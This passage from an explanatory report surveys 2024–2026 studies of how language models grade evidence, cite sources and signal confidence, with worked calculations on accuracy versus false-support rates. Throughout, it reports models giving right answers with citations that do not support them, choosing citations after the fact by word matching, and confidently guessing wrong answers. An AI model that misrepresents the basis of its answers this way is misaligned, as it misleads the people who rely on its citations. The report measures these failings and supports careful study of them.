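Grades can be no better than chance without being inflated, and the results for each grade only hint at the direction of the errors. Without examples, the models beat the estimator by 14 percentage points on "moderate" claims but did about 40 points worse on "low" and "very low" ones. This would happen if they often answered "moderate" by default, overrating weak evidence and underrating strong evidence. With examples, they beat the estimator by 20 points on "high" claims, though there were only 77 of these.

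Nearly three-quarters of the test claims had a grade of low or very low, so even if most of the errors were upwards, that might not show that the models tend to overrate evidence. A program that picked grades at random would have a mean signed error of about +0.45 of a grade on this test.

Models can also misjudge the strength of evidence when they read the study itself. In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) gave two OpenAI models full papers about genetic variants. They asked the models whether laboratory experiments showed a variant to be damaging or harmless, and how strong that evidence was on a four-level scale. The better model, o4-mini, was right about which way the evidence pointed in 96 per cent of the cases it decided, but both models matched the experts' strength ratings only 34 to 36 per cent of the time.

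Saadat and Fellay suggest that the strength of evidence depends on details such as how well the laboratory method had been validated, which a paper may mention only in a figure or supplement. These accuracy figures do not show whether the wrong grades were too high or too low. However, the weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, made one-sided errors about which way the evidence pointed. It recognised only 37 per cent of the variants that experts considered harmless on this evidence, compared with 83 per cent for o4-mini.

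### Search results rated too relevant

There is clearer evidence of inflated grades in tests of search engines, where judges rate how relevant a passage is to a query. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared four small open models with human assessors on a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). These are the results on the more recent of two standard test collections:

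| Model | Rated too high | Rated too low | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 67% | 5% | +0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 7% | +0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 8% | +0.69 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45% | 7% | +0.52 |

Results on the older collection were similar. Most errors were modest: the models rated irrelevant passages as slightly or moderately relevant, and rarely as perfect. The models' confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to their own label, did not help identify the errors. Qwen's confidence averaged 97.7 per cent when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 97.4 per cent when it did so wrongly.

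Some of this imbalance comes from the limits of the scale, which don't affect a direct comparison of two passages. Yu and colleagues had the models choose the better of two passages, then choose again with the order reversed. The models picked the worse passage both times in only 4 to 10 per cent of cases. In 24 to 45 per cent, they chose a different passage the second time, so they often could not tell which was better.

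Length also affected the grades. When another model rewrote passages without changing their meaning, shorter versions tended to get lower grades, and longer versions of the least relevant passages got higher ones even though they contained no new information.

Relevance is a looser standard than support. A page about the migraine drug's side effects is somewhat relevant to whether the drug eases pain, but it doesn't support any answer. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about how models weigh support, and all four models it tested are small. Still, Verma also says that models accept citations to the wrong page of the right case because they give credit for the right subject.

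### When a trial report leaves out its methods

Reviewers who combine the results of several trials also rate how far each trial's methods could have distorted its findings. The standard checklist, RoB 2, includes questions about *allocation concealment*, meaning that the staff who enrol patients cannot know which treatment the next patient will get. Staff who do know might steer sicker patients towards the placebo. If the migraine report states only that patients were "randomly assigned", a reviewer cannot tell whether the staff knew, and should record that the information is missing.

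In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered the checklist for ten trials of drugs for brittle bone disease. Overall, its answers agreed well with those of human reviewers, with a weighted kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when a report did not describe allocation concealment, GPT-4o frequently answered "yes" anyway, relying on hints such as the label "prospective RCT" (randomised controlled trial) or the name of a well-known hospital.

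GPT-4o also rated the measurement of results as low-risk whenever a trial included an objective measure, such as a laboratory test, even if other results depended on the opinions of people who knew which drug the patient was taking. Both patterns make a trial look more reliable than its report justifies. Ten trials are too few to establish how common these patterns are.

In a larger study, all four models tested rated trials more harshly overall than human reviewers had. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) had the models use RoB 2 to rate 100 trials as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and compared the results with published human ratings. However, the models missed many of the trials that people had rated high-risk. ChatGPT o3 caught 55 per cent of them, DeepSeek v3 caught 50 per cent, Grok 3 caught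 20 per cent and Gemini Flash 2.0 caught 5 per cent.

These results are consistent with each other if the models often chose "some concerns". A model that gives sound and bad trials alike this middle rating can underrate the evidence on average and still overrate the weakest trials.

The human ratings are a weak standard here. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another on RoB 2. The models reached 0.06 to 0.13 with the published ratings. They also failed to find the trials' published protocols, which reviewers need for one part of the checklist, but overall agreement did not improve when the researchers filled in the human rating for that part. GPT-4o's much higher kappa is not directly comparable, because it measures agreement on individual questions and gives credit for near misses.

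### Ratings close to those of experts

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares how models and experts rate the strength of evidence. The question, still unsettled, was whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. Four models rated 24 papers, and three experts from a panel that included cancer doctors, virologists and pathologists also rated each paper.

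On a scale from 1 to 5 for strength of evidence, most of the models' ratings were within one point of the experts' consensus. Where they differed, GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter than the experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly more lenient. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups on this scale, although its overall test gives a p-value of 0.0197, below its own threshold of 0.05. With only 24 papers, small differences would be hard to confirm or rule out.

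The Gemini models were much more lenient on a more detailed task. The experts and models also judged each paper against ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, such as whether the infection comes before the disease and whether more exposure brings more risk. A paper gained a point for each criterion it helped to meet and lost one for each it refuted. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano gave totals close to the experts', but both Gemini models gave significantly higher totals, often because they awarded points where the support was indirect or absent.

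One of the papers used public data to compare changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates. This comparison cannot show that any of the women with cancer had the virus. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the paper 8 points out of 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it all 10, including credit for evidence on prevention. The researchers concluded from the explanations that the models had understood the paper but interpreted the criteria far too broadly.

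GPT-5 was stricter on only some questions. When asked how much each paper added to the case that the virus causes breast cancer, GPT-5 and both Gemini models tended to give slightly higher ratings than the experts.

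## Can a correct answer come with the wrong evidence?

A model can answer a question correctly and still cite a passage that does not support the answer. Suppose it correctly says that patients on the migraine drug had less pain, but cites the page of the report on how the researchers recruited them. An accuracy score counts this as a success, but the citation is a false attribution, like the ones GPT-5 made when defending wrong verdicts, and a reader who follows it will not find the result. Tests that score answers and evidence separately often find right answers with poor evidence, though the rate varies widely between tests.

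### Right answers, wrong passages

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 41 pages. With each answer, a model had to give the page and box coordinates of every paragraph, table or figure it relied on.

The researchers used AI models to write the questions and choose the reference evidence. They hid one passage or table at a time from a strong model and marked the hidden item as crucial if the model could no longer answer. They also dropped questions that a model could answer without any document.

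They then calculated two scores. For the answer score, another model graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the average to a scale of 100. The strict score is the percentage of questions with an answer grade of at least 4 and good evidence. Evidence counted as good if the boxes matched at least 60 per cent of the crucial items, or if the judging model rated the cited passages' support for the answer at least 4 out of 5.

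| Model | Answer score | Strict score | Crucial pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 58% |

One score is an average grade and the other is a share of questions, so the gap between them is not the share of right answers with wrong evidence. But the scores do imply a rough minimum. If the grades are whole numbers, Qwen3.6-Plus must have earned a 4 or 5 on at least 65 per cent of its answers to average 85.9. Only 17.5 per cent of its answers passed the strict test, so it gave a right answer with inadequate evidence for nearly half of all the questions, at minimum. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 9 per cent for GPT-5.4.

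In one case, a contract allowed five one-year extensions, and the models had to find the hourly rates for each extension. GPT-5.4 gave the right rates, starting at $170 for a technical lead, and named the right table. But it drew its box around a different price table, which lists $145 for the first year.

When models gave the right answer but failed the strict test, they had usually cited the wrong evidence rather than drawn an imprecise box around the right evidence. Ma and colleagues sorted the answers that failed the test and found that, depending on the model, 35 to 52 per cent were right answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong item. Only 1 to 5 per cent were right answers with an imprecise box around a crucial item, and the rest were wrong answers.

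This check rules out slightly misplaced boxes but not badly misplaced ones. GPT-5.4 had presumably read the price table it named, and in another example Qwen3-VL-235B drew boxes around blank areas. Halving the number of pixels lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score only from 72.3 to 66.8, but lowered its strict score from 22.5 to 11.8. Some models may therefore have found the evidence and failed to point to it. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received full-resolution pages and still cited only half of the crucial ones.

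Above an evidence score of about 30 out of 100, answer scores generally rose as the evidence improved. Ma and colleagues suggest that finding the right passage helps a model to answer. When they gave four open models only the pages with the evidence, answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. Giving the models one relevant document instead of several raised scores by 5 to 13 points. Having less to search helps, but evidence and answer scores could also rise together because some questions are easier both to answer and to find evidence for.

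### Correct labels without enough evidence

Sometimes a model gives the right answer even though the source contains no adequate evidence for it. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that read an interview and judge whether the person has a particular symptom of depression. The reference labels come from clinical ratings or questionnaires, which may reflect things the interview never covered. A model that answers "no sleep disturbance" can therefore match the label even if nobody mentioned sleep.

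The researchers added a second label for whether the evidence in the transcript was absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient, based on the combined judgements of three language models. The evidence was absent or partial in 83 per cent of the 2,744 cases, each consisting of one person and one symptom. It was sufficient in 74 per cent of cases in a collection of Chinese psychiatric interviews but only 2 per cent in a larger English collection.

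Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Plus, then judged 87 of the cases. Each matched the reference label 52 times, and all three matched it on the same 42 cases. The transcript had sufficient evidence for the label in only 8 of those 42. It had partial or no evidence in 28, and sufficient evidence for the opposite answer in the other 6.

This result reflects the interviews as much as the models. Only 17 per cent of all cases had sufficient evidence, so 8 out of 42 (19 per cent) is about what one would expect if being right had nothing to do with the evidence. The labels are also fairly easy to match by chance, since the paper's figures imply that a program that always answered that the symptom was "present" would be right in about 56 per cent of all cases.

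The standard for the evidence labels was also especially strict for the absence of a symptom, because a transcript had to rule out every part of it. Under the combined judgements, no transcript had sufficient evidence of absence, so every correct answer of "no symptom" counted as unsupported. But the results were similar when people labelled 120 cases. They agreed with the combined judgements on 76.5 per cent of the cases, and using their labels lowered the average share of correct answers without sufficient evidence only from 82 to 79 per cent.

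### Asking for evidence first, or for no answer

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also tried prompts meant to prevent unsupported answers. In an evidence-first prompt, they told the model to quote a decisive statement by the patient, then check that it concerned the right person, period and symptom. This made almost no difference to the number of correct answers without sufficient evidence, which rose from 43 to 47 for Gemini and fell by one for each of the other two models.

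Another prompt, the sufficiency gate, told the model to decline if the transcript did not contain enough evidence. It had a much larger effect, as these counts, worked out from the paper's percentages, show:

| Model and prompt | Answered, out of 87 | Right | Right with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, direct | 82 | 52 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gate | 30 | 26 | 8 |
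| GPT-5 mini, direct | 83 | 52 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini, gate | 59 | 45 | 10 |
| Qwen-Plus, direct | 69 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen-Plus, gate | 37 | 28 | 7 |

With the gate, the models left between 28 and 57 of the 87 cases unanswered, including a few technical failures. They lost many right answers, but nearly all of those had lacked sufficient evidence. They also gave fewer wrong answers, and Gemini's fell from 30 to 4. Even so, 69 to 78 per cent of the remaining right answers lacked sufficient evidence.

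The usual accuracy score counts each unanswered case against the model. But if these 87 cases resemble the full collection, only about 15 had sufficient evidence, and a model that answered only when it had good grounds would have declined even more often. With so few cases, differences of one or two answers mean little. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and they used lightweight models, so stronger ones might do better.

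### Real papers that do not support the claim

In research, a citation can look sound because the paper exists. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The models had searched medical databases for evidence on unsolved research questions. Only about 35 citations (0.7 per cent) had invented identifiers.

Jeong then had GLM-5.1 read the titles and abstracts of the real papers and judge whether they supported the claims. It judged that 37 per cent of 4,649 citations supported the claim, 47 per cent supported it in part, and 16 per cent did not support it. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was more lenient. It found no support for 11 per cent and partial support for 28 per cent, which leaves about 61 per cent with full support.

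The two judges disagree widely about how many citations fully support their claims, but less about how many lead to the wrong paper. The rate of wrong papers does not seem to result from reading only abstracts, because it was still 16 per cent when a model judged 149 citations from the full text. But people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations in a small check, and experts have not yet reviewed the verdicts.

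In one example, a model wrote that a vaccine was about 91 per cent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure is roughly right, and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

Because the research questions have no settled answers, the audit cannot show how often a right answer came with a wrong citation. But Jeong found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and how well the answer was otherwise grounded in evidence. Some of the questions came with reference answers written by a model. Nearly all of the citations in those answers were real, but about 74 per cent of roughly 360 did not support the claim, so Jeong did not use them as a standard for judging others.

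### Supporting an answer and being its source

Even if a document supports an answer, the model may not have used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the model also relied on the document to produce the statement.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training may write "Berlin" first and then pick a document to cite. If it cites the first document, the citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it isn't faithful because the model didn't use the document to reach the answer. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither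 correct nor faithful.

Some systems always write the answer first and then search for sources to attach. The sources can still help a reader check the answer, but they do not show where it came from. The reader cannot assume that the model would have answered differently if the sources had contained different information.

In the published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe a test of Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They copied a few words from the model's answer into another document and asked the question again. The added words gave the answer no real support, so if the model cited the altered document, it was probably matching words. In the 2024 version, they report that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

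That test had no control to show how often the model would have cited the document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model. In one version, they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But it had cited the passage every time without the planted words, so the high figure is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

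Khan and Bhuyan's main test avoids this problem by adding four words to a passage that the model had not cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to that passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (13 per cent). On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it did so for 3 per cent of claims. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

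Khan and Bhuyan treat these citations as unfaithful, but the test measures how easily a few words can move a citation, which is slightly different from unfaithfulness. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen its citation by matching words. The model may also have added a citation that stays in place to an answer it could already give without the article. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers moved their citations about as often as the original.

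### Google's AI Overviews

Over two billion people see Google's AI Overviews, summaries with citations that appear above the ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) examined Overviews for 3,611 health questions and estimate that the cited pages supported 57 per cent of the cited statements. One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the cited pages. The researchers also had a model grade the Overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found that medical accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements.

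A larger study found far fewer unsupported claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and divided the resulting Overviews into individual claims. A language model compared 98,020 claims with the pages cited in the same Overview:

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 89.0% |
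| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

Altogether, 11.0 per cent of the claims lacked proper support, and 58 per cent of the Overviews contained at least one such claim. When people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

Agnoli and colleagues used detailed medical questions, averaging 44 words, and checked each statement against the pages cited for it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used popular searches and accepted support from any page the Overview cited. They found support for 95 per cent of health claims, but those claims came from only 74 Overviews.

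The 11 per cent figure may also be too high, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Some weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a forecast that was accurate when Google showed it could count as unsupported.

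The study did not test whether the claims were true. One unsupported claim was that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the website AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

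## Are the most accurate models the least reliable about evidence?

The most accurate models are sometimes the least reliable about evidence, but not as a rule. In Verma's test of court citations, the model that would score highest on a typical batch of mostly sound citations also accepts the largest share of bad ones. In PARCEL, the test by Demir and Canbaz, the most accurate model accepts the smallest share. The answer depends on what "least reliable" means and on how many of the claims are sound.

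The statement could mean that accurate models approve more unsupported claims, that they have a higher false-support rate, or that false support makes up a larger share of their errors. The number and the rate rank models in the same order if the models check the same claims. If 50 claims lack support, a model that approves 32 of them does worse on both measures than one that approves 22. The two rankings can differ only when models check different numbers of claims. A law firm that gives its best model ten times as many citations to check may get more false support from it in total, even if that model's rate is lower.

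The share of errors works differently because, as explained earlier, it can also rise when a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

### Court citations when few are bad

Verma gives separate results for wrong pages and valid citations, so a model's accuracy depends on the mix of the two. The figures below assume that 5 per cent of the citations are bad and that all the bad ones lead to a wrong page. They are this report's own calculations from Verma's published rates for court opinions. In a batch of 1,000 citations, 950 are then valid and 50 are bad:

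| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid citations rejected | 950 × 4.1% = 38.95 | 950 × 11.6% = 110.20 | 950 × 34.9% = 331.55 |
| Bad citations accepted | 50 × 63.5% = 31.75 | 50 × 44.5% = 22.25 | 50 × 39.4% = 19.70 |
| All errors | 70.70 | 132.45 | 351.25 |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 86.8% | 64.9% |
| False-support rate | 63.5% | 44.5% | 39.4% |
| False-support share of errors | 31.75 ÷ 70.70 = 45% | 22.25 ÷ 132.45 = 17% | 19.70 ÷ 351.25 = 6% |
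| Chance that a "supported" verdict is false | 31.75 ÷ 942.80 = 3.4% | 22.25 ÷ 862.05 = 2.6% | 19.70 ÷ 638.15 = 3.1% |

Here the claim holds on all three readings. Opus is the most accurate of the three models, and it has the most false support, the highest false-support rate and the largest share of errors of this kind.

This happens because leniency raises accuracy when nearly all the citations are valid. With 950 valid citations and 50 bad ones, rejecting one percentage point fewer of the valid citations avoids 9.5 errors, while catching one percentage point more of the bad ones avoids half an error. A program that approved every citation without reading it would be 95 per cent accurate, making it more accurate than any of the 14 configurations Verma tested.

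Opus and GPT-5 have similar d′ values, so Opus scores higher mainly because it approves citations more readily, which suits a batch with few bad ones. GPT-4o's d′ is about half as high, at 0.66, but its false-support rate is the lowest of the three because it rejects so many citations.

The three models differ much less for a lawyer who reads only the verdict "supported". Without a check, 5 per cent of the citations would be bad. Of the citations that Opus approves, 3.4 per cent are bad, compared with 2.6 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4o approves fewer bad citations than GPT-5, but it also approves so few valid ones that its "supported" verdicts are slightly less trustworthy.

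The ranking by accuracy changes as bad citations become more common. If b is the share of bad citations, Opus and GPT-5 make equally many errors when

$$0.041(1-b) + 0.635b = 0.116(1-b) + 0.445b$$

Collecting terms gives 0.190b = 0.075(1 − b), so b = 0.075 ÷ 0.265, or about 28 per cent. If b is higher than that, GPT-5 is more accurate and also has the lower false-support rate, so the claim about accurate models is false for this pair.

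The 5 per cent is an assumption, and real briefs also contain bad citations that are easier to catch. If half of the bad citations led to unrelated cases instead of wrong pages, Opus would accept about 32 per cent of them and GPT-5 about 22 per cent. Opus would still do worse, but by 10 points instead of 19. The calculation also uses each model's rejection rate for all valid citations, including some without an exact page number, even though the bad citations in the batch have one.

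Three models could easily give a misleading picture, so this calculation covers all 14 configurations. The more accurate ones tended to have higher false-support rates on court opinions, where the rank correlation was about 0.45, but not on lawyers' briefs, where it was about −0.1. Even on court opinions, a highly accurate model could have a low false-support rate. Opus again came first for accuracy and accepted 46 per cent of the wrong pages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, at about 88 per cent accuracy, and accepted only 17 per cent, which tied for the lowest rate.

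### The most accurate model on PARCEL

For PARCEL, the false-support share of errors in the last column below is this report's own calculation from Demir and Canbaz's published rates:

| Model | Accuracy | False-support rate | False-support share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.5% | 74–91% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 59–69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 46–54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 6.2% | 64–71% |
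| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 77–79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 9.0% | 66–71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 74–76% |

The most accurate models are not the least reliable when measured by false-support rate. More accurate models have lower rates, except for Kimi and GLM, which swap places by a small margin. This is partly because three-quarters of the claims in PARCEL are unsupported and the models rarely reject supported ones, so accuracy on the test mostly reflects how well a model handles unsupported claims.

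If 95 per cent of the claims were supported, Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably overtake Kimi and GLM in accuracy. It approves 10 per cent of the unsupported claims, more than twice as many as either of them, but it almost never rejects a supported one. Demir and Canbaz round their figures too much for this to be certain.

The idea that the most accurate models are the least reliable about evidence seems to have more support when reliability is measured by the share of a model's errors that are wrong approvals of unsupported claims. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest accuracy and possibly the largest share. Demir and Canbaz do not publish the number of errors, but it can be estimated from the error rates. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved 3.47 per cent of 2,547 unsupported claims, or about 88. It misjudged 4 per cent of the 1,698 refuted claims (68), 5 per cent of the 849 not-stated claims (42) and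 almost none of the supported ones, for a total of about 110 errors. Wrong approvals therefore make up about 80 per cent of its errors.

GLM-4.7 wrongly approved 3.97 per cent of the unsupported claims, or about 101, which is about 50 per cent of its roughly 204 errors. Wrong approvals make up a much larger share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, even though it approved 13 fewer unsupported claims.

The difference comes from another kind of mistake, marking not-stated claims as refuted, which GLM did about 97 times and Gemini 3 Flash about 11 times. If GLM judged all of those claims correctly and its other answers stayed the same, its share would rise from 50 to about 95 per cent and its accuracy from 94 to about 97 per cent. It would be more accurate but look less reliable about evidence, even though it approved the same unsupported claims as before.

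Someone who only wants to know whether a decision supports a claim might not count these confusions as errors. Without them, false support makes up at least 89 per cent of each model's errors, and most of the gap between the two models disappears.

Rounding matters most for Gemini 3 Flash because it made so few errors. An accuracy of "97 per cent" could be anything from 96.5 to 97.5, or between 85 and 119 errors. Exactly 97 per cent would mean 102 errors, and dividing 88 by 102 gives 87 per cent, not 80. The rounded results for each type of claim rule out fewer than about 98 errors, so the share must lie between 74 and 91 per cent.

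That range includes the shares for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for Llama 3.3, which is the least accurate of the seven models. Llama's errors are about as one-sided as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Llama makes roughly six times as many. So the one-sidedness of a model's errors on PARCEL has no clear connection with its accuracy.

### Choosing findings that a study did not report

In materials science, the strongest general-purpose model was also the most careful. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 330 multiple-choice problems built from real research on materials for uses such as aircraft, computer chips and fusion reactors. Each problem describes a study and some of its evidence, then asks what the study found or what its data show. In 232 problems, more than one option can be correct, so a model has to decide how many to select.

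When the five general-purpose models got one of these 232 problems wrong, they had usually chosen at least one option that the study did not support. This was true of 83 per cent of their wrong answers, and 49 per cent contained every correct option plus at least one unsupported one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an average of 3.03 options per problem, while the reference answers contain an average of 2.33.

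GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the five, at 53.7 per cent. It chose all the correct options plus at least one extra on 19 per cent of the problems, compared with 35 to 49 per cent for the other four. A smaller Qwen model that the researchers had trained further on materials science scored 55.4 per cent and made this mistake on only 5 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra tended to make the opposite error, leaving out correct options on 30 per cent of the problems. In one problem about a copper alloy strengthened with graphene, it correctly calculated how much one mechanism adds to the alloy's strength, but selected none of the comparisons of overall strength, on the grounds that the evidence did not establish any of them. Chen and colleagues accept that this mechanism alone does not determine the overall strength, so a strict reader might prefer the model's answer even though it lost marks.

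The scoring rule partly explains why the most careful models scored highest. An answer with some of the correct options and no wrong ones gets half a mark, while an answer with any wrong option gets nothing. If all of GPT-6 Astra's incomplete answers contained no wrong options, half marks for them would account for about 10 of its 53.7 points. A rule that penalised missing and wrong options equally would have favoured it less.

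Comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra depends less on that rule. Sol's score of 51.4 per cent is not significantly different from Astra's, but Sol was one of the four models that added unsupported options to answers that were already complete on at least 35 per cent of the problems. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore differ by a factor of about two in how often they do this.

FrontierMat also differs from a test of whether a source supports a claim, because in many of its problems the model had to predict a withheld result from the description. In those problems, an "unsupported" option is one that the study did not confirm, and the model could not have rejected it just by reading more carefully.

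### Contracts that do not mention the point

Models with similar average scores can behave differently in contract review too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, had ten models check 17 standard statements, such as one about whether the recipient may copy confidential information, against each of 123 contracts. The models had to decide whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Several models had almost the same accuracy, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 82.6 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 82.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 82.4.

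The researchers then examined four of the models more closely on one statement from each of 93 contracts. They asked about each statement in four different ways, three times each. One of the four was Jev, a cheap and fast model that picks from a fixed set of answers. The two figures for supported statements are this report's own calculation from the others:

| Right verdict | Statements | Jev | Claude Sonnet 5 |
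|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 38 | 87% | 91% |
| Contradicted | 13 | 92% | 66% |
| Not mentioned | 42 | 60% | 85% |
| All | 93 | 75% | 85% |

Sonnet leads by nine points overall. It leads by 25 points on statements that the contract does not mention but trails by 26 points on contradictions, although 13 contradicted statements are too few to conclude much from that deficit. On the statements the contract does not mention, the more accurate model was the more reliable one, which counts against the claim that the most accurate models are the least reliable about evidence.

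A model that misjudges an unmentioned statement may call it contradicted instead of supported, so these figures are not false-support rates. Jev gave the same wrong verdict all twelve times on 17 statements, 13 of which the contract did not mention. Jev called eight of those 13 contradicted and five supported.

Jev was also more consistent than Sonnet. It gave the same verdict all twelve times on 84 of the 93 statements, while Sonnet did so on 76. But only 80 per cent of Jev's unanimous verdicts were right, compared with 92 per cent of Sonnet's, so someone who took consistency as a sign of good evidence would trust the wrong model.

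Which model is more accurate can depend on the mix of statements. On the 93 statements, Sonnet was 84.7 per cent accurate and Terra 80.0 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues weighted the three types of statement equally, Terra led by 81.2 to 80.6 per cent. Terra's lead is tiny, but a claim about "the most accurate model" needs to specify the mix of statements.

### Accuracy and confidence

A model can also be unreliable by sounding surer than its evidence allows. For instance, the biology classifier that made the best forecasts in the study by Igoe and colleagues changed its probabilities more than twice as much as each result justified. In a small experiment on guessing people's ages, by contrast, the most accurate model was too cautious and the least accurate was far too confident.

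For Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the material was three handwritten answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had written them for extra credit in a biology exam. The boy's answer is the most formal and hesitant, and the oldest writer's is about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match each answer to a writer and give their confidence:

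| Model | Right matches | Average confidence | Boy's answer credited to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

Guessing at random would give 33 per cent accuracy. Claude Fable 5's confidence was 27 points below its accuracy, while DeepSeek V4's was 65 points above. The models in between followed no clear order, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the second most accurate and the second most confident.

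Lee calls this a case study, and it can't support a general conclusion about confidence. The models saw the same three texts every time, so Fable's 94 per cent mostly means that it solved one puzzle repeatedly. Writing style is weak evidence of age, and 67 per cent might be a sensible level of confidence for such puzzles in general. When Lee removed the three labels and asked for an age, Fable's estimate for the boy was close enough only 26 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's never was.

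The task also has no source that could support or refute an answer. It still shows that the most accurate model in a group need not be the most overconfident, and that a very inaccurate model can be very confident.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

The strongest support for the claim in recent models comes from a test of general knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no documents and could not search. The researchers told them to answer only if they were confident, because no answer was better than a wrong one.

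One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the researchers' main measures besides accuracy are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

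The hallucination rate resembles the false-support rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so guessing no longer helps unless the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

Some of the results from 2025 were:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
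|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

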